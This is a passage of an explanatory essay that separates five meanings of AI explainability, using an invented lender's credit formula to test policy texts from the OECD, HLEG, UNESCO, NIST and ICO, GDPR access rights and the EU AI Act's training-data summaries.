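# Five Meanings of Explainability in AI and How to Test for Each

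## What there is to explain in an AI system

Explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people can get and understand an account of what a system does and why. It matters most where an organisation uses AI to make decisions about people, such as whether to lend them money or interview them for a job.

Researchers have not agreed on what an explanation of an AI system should contain. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of earlier work, found that some scholars take explainability to mean showing which inputs influenced an output, while others take it to mean anything that makes a system easier to understand. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of ethics guidelines and found transparency, under which they included explainability, in 73. But the guidelines differed on what organisations should disclose, which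 could be source code, the use of data or a system's limitations. A bank could therefore publish all its source code, and a customer could still reasonably complain that nobody had explained why the bank turned her down.

### A lender's formula and one refusal

Take an invented lender that scores every loan applicant with one line of arithmetic:

score = 500 + 2 × income + 5 × savings − 40 × late payments − 30 if the address lies in district D

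Income and savings are in thousands of euros, and "late payments" is the number on the applicant's record. The lender approves every application that scores 560 or more and refuses the rest.

Ana applies. Her record shows an income of 30, savings of 2, one late payment and an address in district D.

| Item | Ana's record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 500 |
| Income | 30 | +60 |
| Savings | 2 | +10 |
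| Late payments | 1 | −40 |
| Address in district D | yes | −30 |
| Score | | 500 |

Ana gains 70 points and loses 70, so her final score happens to equal the formula's starting score. That is 60 points too low for approval, so the lender refuses the loan.

Real models are rarely this simple. A simple model has the advantage that a person can follow and check each step from the input to the decision by hand. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) calls this property simulatability.

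Additive scores of this kind do exist, though. In March 2026 the German credit agency SCHUFA introduced a score with twelve criteria. The old method used about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. Each criterion earns points, and the score is their sum, on a scale of 100 to 999. Someone with no payment disruptions, for example, gets 264 points for that. SCHUFA tells consumers that they can calculate the score themselves without statistical expertise. mobiFlip's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) relays an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that SCHUFA also has other models, some of them more complex, including a separate score for mortgages. A person who has recomputed the public score may therefore not have seen the score used for their application.

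### The parts of the system

The lender's formula is a model, a mathematical function that turns information about a case into a score or some other output. Income, savings, late payments and district are its features, the information it takes in. The numbers 2, 5, −40 and −30, together with the starting value of 500, are its weights. The formula does not show how those weights were chosen. A credit officer could have picked them from experience, or a program could have worked them out from records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. In the second case, those records are the model's training data.

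Training data is easy to confuse with the data about the person being assessed. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), a consultation draft from the UK's data protection regulator and its national institute for data science and AI, distinguishes the personal data an organisation uses to train and test a model from the personal data it later feeds in to decide about individuals. Mistakes in the two have different remedies. Suppose the lender has recorded a late payment that Ana never made. Correcting her record raises her score to 540 and changes nothing for anyone else. Suppose instead that the training data included only a handful of borrowers from district D, who happened to default. The −30 is then suspect for everyone who lives there, and correcting Ana's file won't fix it.

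Source code is the human-readable program that trains or runs a system. The lender's code might only load the weights from a separate file, multiply and add, so someone could read all of it without seeing the −30 for district D. Larsson and Heintz (2020) report in *Transparency in artificial intelligence* that unfair outcomes in learned models tend to emerge from the way data and learning interact, and that a review of the code is very unlikely to reveal them.

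A learned model also has an objective, the outcome its developers trained it to predict. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) lists the objective among the things a decision-maker could disclose, along with how it relates to the criteria one would ideally use. The objective and the ideal criteria can differ considerably. A lender may want to know who can afford a loan but train its model to predict who will miss a payment in the first year, because that is what its records show.

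The lender turns Ana's score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, which is chosen separately from the model. If the lender had set the threshold at 500 instead of 560, Ana would have got her loan with the same weights and the same record. Explaining why she scored 500 therefore explains only part of why the lender refused her. The rest is the reason for setting the threshold at 560, which may have to do with how many bad loans the lender is willing to carry. Separating the score from the threshold also helps in testing decisions. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which argues that people need rights to test algorithmic decisions as evidence, gives the example of a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80. With exact figures like these, one can test which changes to the input would have altered the result, which human judgements rarely allow.

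ICO and The Alan Turing Institute describe two ways an organisation can use a model's output. The simpler is to act on it automatically. The other is to have a "human in the loop" who considers the output along with other information and then decides. If a loan officer makes the decision this way, the officer's reasons are part of what there is to explain, and we can't find them by studying the model.

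It also matters who holds each part. The provider develops a system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions. Ana, the decision subject, normally deals only with the deployer. If the lender bought its model, its staff can tell her why the threshold is 560 but may not know where the −30 came from. Whoever holds a part can also disclose it to some people and not to others. Cofone and Strandburg treat disclosure as a series of choices about what to reveal, when, to whom and on what legal grounds, rather than a single choice between secrecy and full disclosure.

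### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation accounts for how the model behaves across all cases. One global question, from Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), is how much weight a credit model puts on yearly income across all cases. For the invented lender, the global explanation is the formula, which subtracts 40 points from every applicant's score for each late payment. The table of Ana's points, compared with the threshold, is a local explanation.

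This formula is so simple that anyone who has the global explanation and Ana's record can derive the local explanation. But Ana cannot tell from the formula alone whether the lender has one late payment on file for her or two. And a regulator who worries about district D cannot tell from Ana's table alone whether the lender deducts 30 points from all the district's residents or treats Ana specially.

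Global summaries and explanations of individual decisions differ more in more complicated models, because features interact. For example, a late payment might lower the score by 60 points for applicants with little in savings and by 20 points for those with a lot. If the two groups were equally large, "a late payment lowers the score by 40 points" would be correct on average but wrong for every applicant. A global summary can therefore be accurate as an average and still mislead the person who relies on it.

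Explanations can also differ in timing. A local explanation usually follows a decision, but Vaassen (2022) points out in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that one can also explain a hypothetical case, as when a future applicant asks which factors would count if she applied. According to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), many policy texts provide for explainability without specifying whether explanations should be local or global, or whether people should get them before or after the decision.

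### Rules, learned scores and language models

How hard it is to explain an output depends a good deal on how the model was built. In the older approach, people write the rules. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis. A large set of rules may be tedious to follow, but a person wrote each one and could in principle explain why.

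In a learned scoring model, a training program sets the weights from examples. Some of these models remain readable. Górski counts logistic regression among them. This standard credit-scoring method converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, and someone with the right training can read off what each feature does. Large neural networks pass the inputs through many layers of calculation and are not readable in this way, so their developers typically use a separate method to explain the output afterwards (a post hoc explanation). The factor that drives a result may not even be named in such a model. In one of Vaassen's examples, the quality of a candidate's references could determine who gets a job although nothing in the code mentions references, because the model encodes that information only implicitly.

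Large language models produce text, and the largest have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (roughly, weights), according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). The paper argues that even full access to them may not reveal what led to a particular output. A language model can also write fluent reasons for its answer, but these are faithful only if they report what actually produced the answer.

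Suzuki (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that an AI system working in a complex environment cannot both perform well and have an explanation that is interpretable to people and completely faithful. The lender's formula is its own explanation, both readable and completely faithful. If borrowers' circumstances are complex enough for the theorem to apply, the lender's predictions must be worse as a result. Suzuki concludes that most applications should give up on complete faithfulness and aim to explain the parts that matter for the purpose at hand, which makes it important to know what that purpose is.

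### Five meanings of explainability

People who ask for an explainable system may want any of five things. Each puts a duty on somebody for somebody else's benefit.

- In the data-use meaning, the provider and the deployer tell decision subjects, and often regulators or the public, what data they used to build the model and what data about the person they fed into it.
- In the code-access meaning, the provider lets someone who can read the source code, such as an auditor or a court's expert, inspect it.
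- In the causal meaning, the provider or the deployer puts the person who asks in a position to grasp what caused an output and how the output would change if those causes changed.
- In the autonomy meaning, the deployer gives the people its decisions affect the information they need to direct their own lives, early enough for them to act on it.
- In the contestability meaning, the deployer gives decision subjects the means to challenge a decision and to have somebody review and correct it.

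The causal and autonomy meanings follow Vaassen, who calls a system transparent to a person to the extent that the person is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. By this definition, a system can be transparent to its engineers but opaque to Ana.

A lender can satisfy one of these demands and fail another. Suppose it tells Ana that the late payment took 40 points off her score and her address took off 30. She now knows what lowered her score, but if the late payment is a mistake and the lender has no procedure for reporting it, she cannot challenge the refusal. Another lender might use a model that nobody understands but have a credit officer reconsider any refusal on request. Walmsley, in *AI and the Value of Transparency*, argues that this kind of contestability may be an acceptable alternative when no one can explain how a system reached its output.

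Not everyone would count autonomy and contestability as kinds of explainability. Jobin and colleagues treated "autonomy" as a separate principle and put "challenge" under justice and fairness. But in practice these demands arrive mixed together, as the reception of the new SCHUFA score suggests. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) published a complaint from a person whose rating had dropped to "good" although they could see no worsening in their finances, and who called the drop "neither transparent nor justified". Anyone can add up the published points, twelve numbers in all, to get the new score. But this person seems to have wanted to know why the agency now rated them lower than before and whether it was right to, and they could not learn either from the sum.

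## Finding out which meaning a document uses

A clause that requires AI to be "explainable" can usually be read in several of the five ways, and some cost more to comply with than others. The invented lender could meet a data-use duty by sending Ana a list of what it holds on her, but to meet a contestability duty it would have to pay someone to reconsider refusals. Anyone trying to comply, or to check whether someone else has, must therefore first find out which duty the document imposes. The word "explainable" rarely settles this, and neither do "transparent" and "interpretable", which only some authors treat as synonyms for it.

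### Five questions for any clause

It helps to put the same questions to every clause and write down the answers, including "not specified" where the text gives none.

1. What must somebody disclose?
2. To whom?
3. When?
4. What should the recipient then be able to do?
5. What would count as failure?

The fourth answer is usually the most useful for identifying the meaning. For example, two clauses may both require a lender to disclose the factors behind a refusal, one so that applicants can appeal and the other so that engineers can find faults. The lender needs somebody to hear appeals only under the first clause.

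| The recipient should be able to | Meaning | A failure at Ana's lender |
|---|---|---|
| know what data went into the model and the decision | data-use | Ana cannot find out that the lender used her address |
| inspect the program | code-access | An auditor asks for the code and gets a brochure |
| say what caused an output and what would change it | causal | Ana learns that she scored 500, but not that the late payment cost her 40 points |
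| make choices about their own life | autonomy | Ana learns that district D lowers scores only after she has moved there |
| get a decision reviewed and corrected | contestability | Ana proves that the late payment was not hers, and nobody has the power to change the refusal |

One way to answer the question about failure is to imagine a lender that does the least the wording permits, and ask whether anyone could show a breach. For example, the clause "Lenders shall explain automated decisions to applicants" is clear about the recipient and more or less clear about the timing, but it does not specify what the lender must disclose or what the applicant should be able to do with it. A lender that wrote "your score was too low" to every refused applicant could argue that it had complied. The next step is to look for a definition, a preamble or an official commentary that states the purpose.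 If there is none, the clause has no settled meaning, and the safest course is to ask whoever wrote it or to meet the most demanding plausible reading.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Robbins (2019) collects several demands for explainability that are useful for practising these distinctions. The Public Voice, a civil society coalition, says everyone has "the right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them", including the factors and the logic. This demand uses the causal meaning and does not mention appeal. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, wants AI used in court decisions to come with an explanation "auditable by a competent human authority". That explanation is for the authority, so a court could comply without telling the defendant anything. Google promises "relevant explanations, and appeal", which sounds like contestability, although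 Google would presumably decide what is relevant. Robbins also notes that a company can be open about its training data and still be unable to explain a single decision, so a data-use clause does not count as a causal one just because both appear under the heading "transparency".

### The OECD principle, line by line

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in May 2024), adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Principle 1.3, on "transparency and explainability", calls on those who develop, deploy or operate AI to provide "meaningful information" for four purposes.

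Under (i), the information should foster a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations. Under (ii), it should make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system. Neither concerns a particular decision, and a notice on the lender's website would probably satisfy both. Such a notice might help Ana decide whether to apply there, so these lines come closest to the autonomy meaning.

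Line (iii) is about explanation in the ordinary sense. "Where feasible and useful", people should get plain information on the sources of data, factors, processes "and/or" logic behind an output. A lender might take "and/or" as permission to choose among these, and tell Ana only that it got her data from a credit agency. But the line's stated purpose is to let those affected understand the output, and the agency's name would not help Ana do that, so the purpose points to the causal meaning. The qualifier "where feasible and useful" weakens the line because the principle does not specify who judges feasibility.

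Line (iv) covers information that enables people to challenge an output that harms them. This is only half of contestability, because Principle 1.3 requires the lender to give Ana the information to challenge an output but doesn't require anyone to hear her challenge. None of the four lines specifies a time.

The principle contains no exception for source code. The OECD adds one in its accompanying commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, where it states that transparency "does not in general extend" to source code or proprietary datasets, because these may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome and intellectual property law may protect them. "In general" leaves room for exceptions, and in the BOSCO case Spain's Supreme Court ruled in favor of access to the source code of a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The OECD also warns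 in the commentary that requiring explainability may make some systems less accurate and may burden small firms. A deployer could cite these warnings to argue that an explanation was not feasible.

National rules that build on the principle vary in the duties they impose. Giardini and Fischer (2024) describe them as a patchwork, in which governments share the same concerns but choose different requirements. A reference to Principle 1.3 in a national law therefore doesn't establish which meaning of explainability the law uses, and the reader also has to apply the five questions to the national text.

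### Four more texts

*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), sets out a transparency requirement with three parts. Traceability means documenting the datasets, labelling and algorithms behind a system's decisions. This creates a record but does not by itself give Ana access to it. Explainability means that people can understand and trace the system's decisions, with explanations suited to the recipient, such as a layperson, regulator or researcher. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do.

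The group wants explanations because without them "a decision cannot be duly contested". Yet it accepts that explaining why a model produced an output is not always possible. For such black boxes it allows substitutes, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about capabilities, as long as the system respects fundamental rights. A deployer with an opaque model could therefore follow the guidelines without explaining any individual output.

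UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) goes further on contestability than the OECD does. It says people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to a designated staff member who can review and correct the decision. UNESCO also differs from the OECD on code, saying that transparency may require sharing code or datasets where there is a serious threat to human rights.

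The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes explainability from interpretability, though others merge the two terms. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its intended purpose. In Ana's case, explainability covers the points table, and interpretability covers the fact that a score of 500 marks her as too risky for this lender. An earlier NIST paper, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), says that an explanation should be meaningful to its recipient and accurately reflect how the system reached its output, and that a system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. All of this concerns understanding, and neither definition requires that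 the person subject to a decision be able to act on the explanation.

Guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and The Alan Turing Institute, finalized in 2020, divides explanations into six types, most of which fit one of the five meanings well. A data explanation covers the data behind the model and the decision. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for an outcome in plain language. A responsibility explanation names who is involved and whom to contact for a human review, and an impact explanation covers what the system's use may mean for the person. Fairness explanations and safety and performance explanations give useful evidence that the system works properly, but they do not explain why Ana was refused.

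The table sets each clause against the five meanings. A dash means that the clause does not provide for that meaning.

| Clause | Data-use | Code-access | Causal | Autonomy | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD 1.3 (i) and (ii) | – | – | – | general notice | – |
| OECD 1.3 (iii) | where feasible and useful | not in general | where feasible and useful | – | – |
| OECD 1.3 (iv) | – | – | – | – | information only |
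| HLEG traceability | records | – | – | – | – |
| HLEG explainability | – | – | where possible | – | as the purpose |
| HLEG communication | – | – | – | yes | – |
| UNESCO | datasets in serious cases | in serious cases | yes | notice that AI is in use | yes |
| NIST | – | – | yes | – | – |
| ICO | yes | – | yes | yes | contact for review |

A text with many filled cells is not necessarily strong. All five texts are recommendations or guidance, and none gives a firm answer to the question of failure. Legal rights to an explanation, such as those in EU law, are a separate matter.

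### What surveys of such documents found

Larger surveys suggest that this variety is normal. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 guidelines and grouped the ethical principles in them into themes. Their "transparency" theme covered eight terms, including explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. The 73 documents they found to mention transparency could therefore include a guideline that only called for companies to announce their use of AI, not to explain its decisions.

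The references in Jobin and colleagues' review give a rough idea of how often each kind of disclosure came up. The review cites seven documents for disclosing a system's limitations, four for data use and three for source code. The three on source code are a position paper from the Greens in the European Parliament, a briefing from the Institute of Business Ethics and the Council of Europe's charter on AI in the courts. Six documents call for a way to appeal or challenge decisions. These references may be examples rather than complete tallies, so I would not rely much on the exact figures.

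Who wrote a document is also a clue to which meaning of explainability it uses. In the review, most proposals for audits came from data protection offices and non-profits, while most proposals for technical solutions came from companies. The sample is geographically uneven, though. The US and the UK together issued more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country issued one of its own.

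In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) collected policy documents from 2018 onwards from government and agency websites in the EU, the US and the UK. They identified common themes and compared these with the research literature on explanation. They list 32 communications, reports and regulations, and list technical standards separately. Their analysis was qualitative, so they give no percentages. They concluded that policies often rest on "coarse notions" of explanation and treat it more as a tool for managing risk than as a way to empower the people affected.

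Much of the trouble Nannini and colleagues describe comes from not specifying who an explanation is for. Policies often refer to "end-users" without making clear whether this means people who use the AI system or people who receive the explanation. At the lender, the user would be the loan officer and the recipient might be Ana. Nannini and colleagues also found that NIST's later risk framework reflected little of its detailed work on explanation, and that the framework lacks specific requirements for particular users and contexts. Their account of EU law covers drafts of the AI Act up to November 2022, so it doesn't describe the Act as adopted.

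*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) offers a scheme for scoring how specific policies are. Its explainability scale runs from "no consideration" to a comprehensive framework that covers different types of explanation and the needs of different stakeholders, and a separate scale rates whether non-experts can understand the system. The scheme measures how much detail a policy contains, so a score alone would not show which of the five meanings the detail serves. A policy with a long chapter on explanation methods could score well on the first scale while giving Ana no way to correct her file.

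A clearer clause may not produce better explanations. In an experiment in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers had to write explanations under one of six versions of a policy. Some versions were a single sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and others added a list of specific requirements. The stated purpose was effective collaboration between people and AI in some versions and preserving people's dignity in others, and the rest stated no purpose. The developers assessed their own compliance, and the differences between the policies had little influence. This suggests that stating a purpose achieves little if nobody else checks the result, though the purpose can still matter to a reader who has to interpret the clause. In a second experiment, the researchers kept one policy and enforced it with a grading rubric.

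### Explicability

Some documents use the rarer word "explicability", which covers two demands. The term comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors. In a 2018 paper for the AI4People project, they examined 47 principles from six declarations on AI ethics and found that most fitted under the four traditional principles of bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), respect for autonomy, and justice. They added explicability as a fifth. Floridi and Cowls kept these five principles in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019).

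Explicability combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). A system can have one without the other. The lender could publish its formula while nobody takes responsibility for the 30 points it deducts for district D, or it could name a director who answers for every refusal but doesn't know how the purchased model works. Intelligibility is close to the causal meaning. Accountability resembles contestability but is weaker, because Ana may know who is responsible for a decision and still have no way to get it changed.

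The HLEG adopted the word "explicability" in 2019 and used it more narrowly, to cover transparent processes, openness about a system's capabilities and purpose, and decisions that are explainable where possible. Its guidelines make accountability a separate requirement. A contract that demands "explicability" without naming a source therefore may or may not include a duty to assign responsibility.

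### A principle in its own right, or a means to others

Floridi's fifth principle started a dispute over whether explainability is a principle in its own right or only a means to something else, and the answer affects how to read these clauses. If it is a principle, a deployer owes an explanation even when nothing else seems to be at stake. If it is only a means, one can ask what the explanation is for and whether something else would serve that purpose equally well.

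Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2023), in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, take the second view. They accept that explanations matter, but argue that the duty to give them always comes from one of the four older principles. Respect for autonomy requires informed consent, and people cannot consent to what they do not understand. Justice requires treating like cases alike, and checking whether a system does this requires some insight into it. Avoiding harm requires some knowledge of how a system might cause it.

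The difficult case is an accurate but opaque medical model, where explainability seems to conflict with doing good. Cortese and colleagues reply that the real conflict is between doing good and whichever other principle the explanation was meant to serve. They conclude that nobody should reject an algorithm for being unexplainable without naming that principle. An algorithm that controls traffic lights may not involve one.

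Robbins objects to the principle on other grounds. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what made it. We expect a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing, and it would be odd to demand that children in general be "explicable". Likewise, a loan refusal requires an explanation whether it came from a person, a formula or a neural network, while a chess move does not.

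Robbins therefore thinks that a general principle would rule out useful low-risk systems. One of his examples is Corti (he spells it "Cortis"), software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. By the figures he cites, it detected cardiac arrests about 30 seconds faster than human operators and was 93% accurate, compared with their 73%. Robbins claims that the software cannot cause harm, since an operator who gets no alert is no worse off than before. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one, which could lead to deaths.

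Cortese and colleagues agree with Robbins that a harmless system may not need explaining, but doubt that anyone can establish harmlessness without some understanding of the system. Suppose software moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. If it underrates the urgency for one group of patients, they wait longer, perhaps without anyone noticing. I find this only partly persuasive, because testing results by group can reveal such a problem without any explanation. Robbins mentions a skin cancer classifier that performed worse on dark skin, and treats this as a fault in its performance, which an account of its reasons would not address.

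His other argument is a catch-22. An explanation helps us judge a decision only if we already know which considerations are acceptable. But if we know that, Robbins argues, we can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. This doesn't seem to follow for Ana's lender. Its staff may be sure that late payments should count and that a home address should not, and still have no idea whether a late payment deserves 40 points or 15. They can learn that from records of past loans. The lender may not need an opaque model, though, if a readable one trained only on acceptable features predicts about as well. That has to be tested for each use, because the answer will vary.

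*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* challenges these critics' idea of a principle. It argues that bioethics originally placed principles between general moral theory and the practical demands of medicine. On this view, explicability can be an "enabling" principle that connects technical requirements to ethical ones, without being an ultimate goal. This answers Cortese and colleagues, who hold that a principle has to be primary, but it is compatible with much of their practical advice. The paper also argues that AI should face a demand that doctors do not, because we can explain human decisions by their social environment but cannot do this for AI.

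*The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) proposes, as a compromise, that explicability is a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. The duty applies only where algorithms are used in morally significant situations, so it doesn't cover games, and greater accuracy in diagnosis may outweigh it. This answers most of the low-risk objection, but it shifts the argument to who may decide that accuracy matters more. For Cheon, the legitimacy of any such trade-off depends on the acceptance or consent of those affected.

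The two philosophers differ most clearly over who should receive the explanation. For Robbins, its main purpose is to keep a human in control of the decision, so it should go to whoever uses the system. Ana may want to know that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her, but only someone with lending expertise can judge whether it should have. He allows that she may need an explanation for other purposes, such as contesting an error. Cheon wants explanations for both decision-makers, who need to exercise their own judgement, and decision subjects, who need good grounds for trusting the result. I think Cheon's answer is better for a lender, because the loan officer can see that 40 points is a reasonable deduction for a late payment, but Ana knows whether she paid late.

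Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, has since gone further and argued that post hoc explanations have no ethical value. He argues that we don't need an explanation when we can check the output directly, as a biopsy checks a diagnosis of skin cancer. If we can't check the output, as with the choice of the best job candidate, we can't tell whether the explanation is correct either. He compares such an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody else can read. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since one can change a model's inputs and see whether its output changes as the explanation predicts. Robbins recommends avoiding black-box models wherever interpretability is required. A clause based on this recommendation would restrict which models a lender may use for loan decisions. Ana's lender would already comply because it uses one line of arithmetic.

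## Disclosing what data is used

Disclosing what data is used can mean telling a person which of their data an organisation used and for what purpose, or telling the public what data a provider used to train a model. People often confuse these two tasks. Ana's lender could show her the late payment on her file without revealing anything about the past borrowers whose records may have produced the 40-point deduction. It could also publish a thorough description of those borrowers, and Ana would still not know whether her own file contains a mistake.

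### Telling a person what is on file

The ICO's *The principles to follow* describes transparency in data protection as openness about who an organisation is and how and why it uses personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to provide this information both in a privacy notice, which people get without asking, and in reply to anyone who requests access to their data.

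Articles 13 and 14 govern the notice. When Ana types her income into the application form, the lender must tell her who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and what rights she has. When the lender gets data from somebody else, such as a record of late payments from a credit agency, it must also tell her the categories of data and their source, normally within a month. If the lender plans to train its next model on Ana's repayments, it must tell her about that further purpose too. The notice need not contain anything specific to Ana, so the lender can send the same one to every applicant.

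The access reply under Article 15 is about her alone. The lender must confirm whether it processes her data and give her a copy, along with the purposes, the recipients, the planned storage period and whatever it knows about the source. It normally has one month to reply, or up to three for complex requests, and the first copy is free. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the person's data, so a list of categories is not enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says people can also request inferred data such as credit scores. Article 15 also includes a right to information about the logic of some automated decisions, which has its own case law.

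For Ana, the two documents might compare as follows.

| | Notice to all applicants | Reply to Ana's request |
|---|---|---|
| Data | income, savings, payment history, address data | income 30, savings 2, one late payment with its date, her street address, district D, score 500 |
| Source | applicants and credit agencies | Ana herself, and a named agency for the late payment |
| Purpose | assessing creditworthiness | assessing her application |

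A tester can give either document to the recipient, ask her to list the data used, their source and their purpose, and then check whether she could spot an error. An organisation can check for this in advance by planting a false late payment in some invented files and counting how many readers notice it.

Ana's notice passes the test for categories, because she can list four of them with their sources and a purpose. It fails the test for errors, because "payment history" would look the same whether the lender had zero or six late payments on file for her. The access reply does better on errors, because if Ana never paid late, she will see at once that the late payments it lists are a mistake.

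Neither document shows that her address lowered her score by 30 points. The words "address data" are accurate, but most applicants would probably assume that the lender needs an address to send letters. The lender could make this misunderstanding less likely by writing "we use your address to calculate your score", which would also give Ana something to ask about. Even then, she would not know how many points she lost. The data-use meaning doesn't require the lender to tell her. To learn that, she would need an explanation in the causal sense.

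### What happens when people ask

Researchers have tested access rights by requesting their own data and recording what came back. In an early study, published in 2018, Ausloos and Dewitte sent requests to 66 online services in 2017, under the law that preceded the GDPR. They concluded that most services did not handle requests adequately, and blamed a lack of awareness, organisation and motivation, as well as differences in how services handled the requests.

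Later studies using GDPR requests got response rates between 55% and 93%, according to a review of earlier work in *Let My Data Go* (2026). These rates measure whether an organisation answered, not whether it answered fully. In 2023, Samarin and colleagues sent access requests under California's privacy law to 109 Android app developers, and *Let My Data Go* describes the under-reporting of collected data as alarming. A researcher can only detect such gaps by knowing independently what the organisation holds. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) instead compared the replies of seven large services, including Amazon, Google and WhatsApp, with their own privacy policies.

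Large services with automated download tools can provide data quickly. *How to Drill Into Silos* (2024) reports that every successful package arrived within six days, and that LinkedIn sent a basic one within 20 minutes. But Apple failed to fulfil the first request for one account and sent an incomplete package for another.

Data brokers, which trade in information about people they may never have dealt with, seem to be much worse. Van Kempen and colleagues requested their own data from all registered brokers for *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), and more than 40% did not respond. Neither did two of the three major US credit agencies. One broker clearly held a researcher's exact current address, because it had used it as an option in its identity quiz, but it never answered the request. Four others added the researcher's email address to their marketing lists.

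*Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) reports that brokers which comply with California's law fulfil a high share of the requests they receive. This figure doesn't contradict the other result, because it excludes brokers that don't comply. Some refusals also have a good reason. When Adhatarao and colleagues identified themselves only by an IP address, every company refused because it could not verify who was asking. A company that accepted such requests might send one person's file to someone else.

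For someone in Ana's position, the agency that reported the late payment matters as much as the lender. If the agency does not respond, she may learn that the record exists but not which creditor reported it.

### The EU's public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and large language models are the main example. The summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights. It should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed.

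Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published on 24 July 2025. The template has three parts: general information about the provider, model and types of data; a list of data sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data; and an account of how the provider dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

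The required detail varies a lot between the fields. For scraped data, a provider must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them, while a small company need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For the size of the text data, a provider only has to tick a range, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling for such ranges after the organisation had proposed exact figures.

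The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the Commission will not audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints and alerts from a panel of independent experts.

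Compliance began slowly. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, which may not have been meant as a summary. They graded these on 242 points, such as whether the provider gave a contact address, with more weight on the important ones. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores.

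The best document, for the Swiss model family Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. In response to the template's question about public data used in training, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question.

More providers published summaries after enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, graded public summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The average grades were about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version they used. No provider listed the specific websites it had crawled itself, although the template calls for them.

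An illustrator may want to know whether a provider trained on her website. From the summary, she learns that the provider used Common Crawl and for what general purpose. But the archive changes with each version, so she can't check whether her pages were in it without knowing which version was used. If the provider doesn't name its crawlers, she also can't spot an error, such as a crawler that ignored her opt-out. Such a summary therefore fails the test in much the same way as Ana's notice.

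The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to lack one. Some of the increase comes from older models, such as Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2. Small open developers still get the best grades. The French company Pleias has A+ on both measures for one summary, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The grades are the lab's judgements, not legal findings, but the AI Office is now investigating compliance. A high grade also doesn't prove that a summary is true, because the graders read the documents without access to the training data.

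### California's AB 2013

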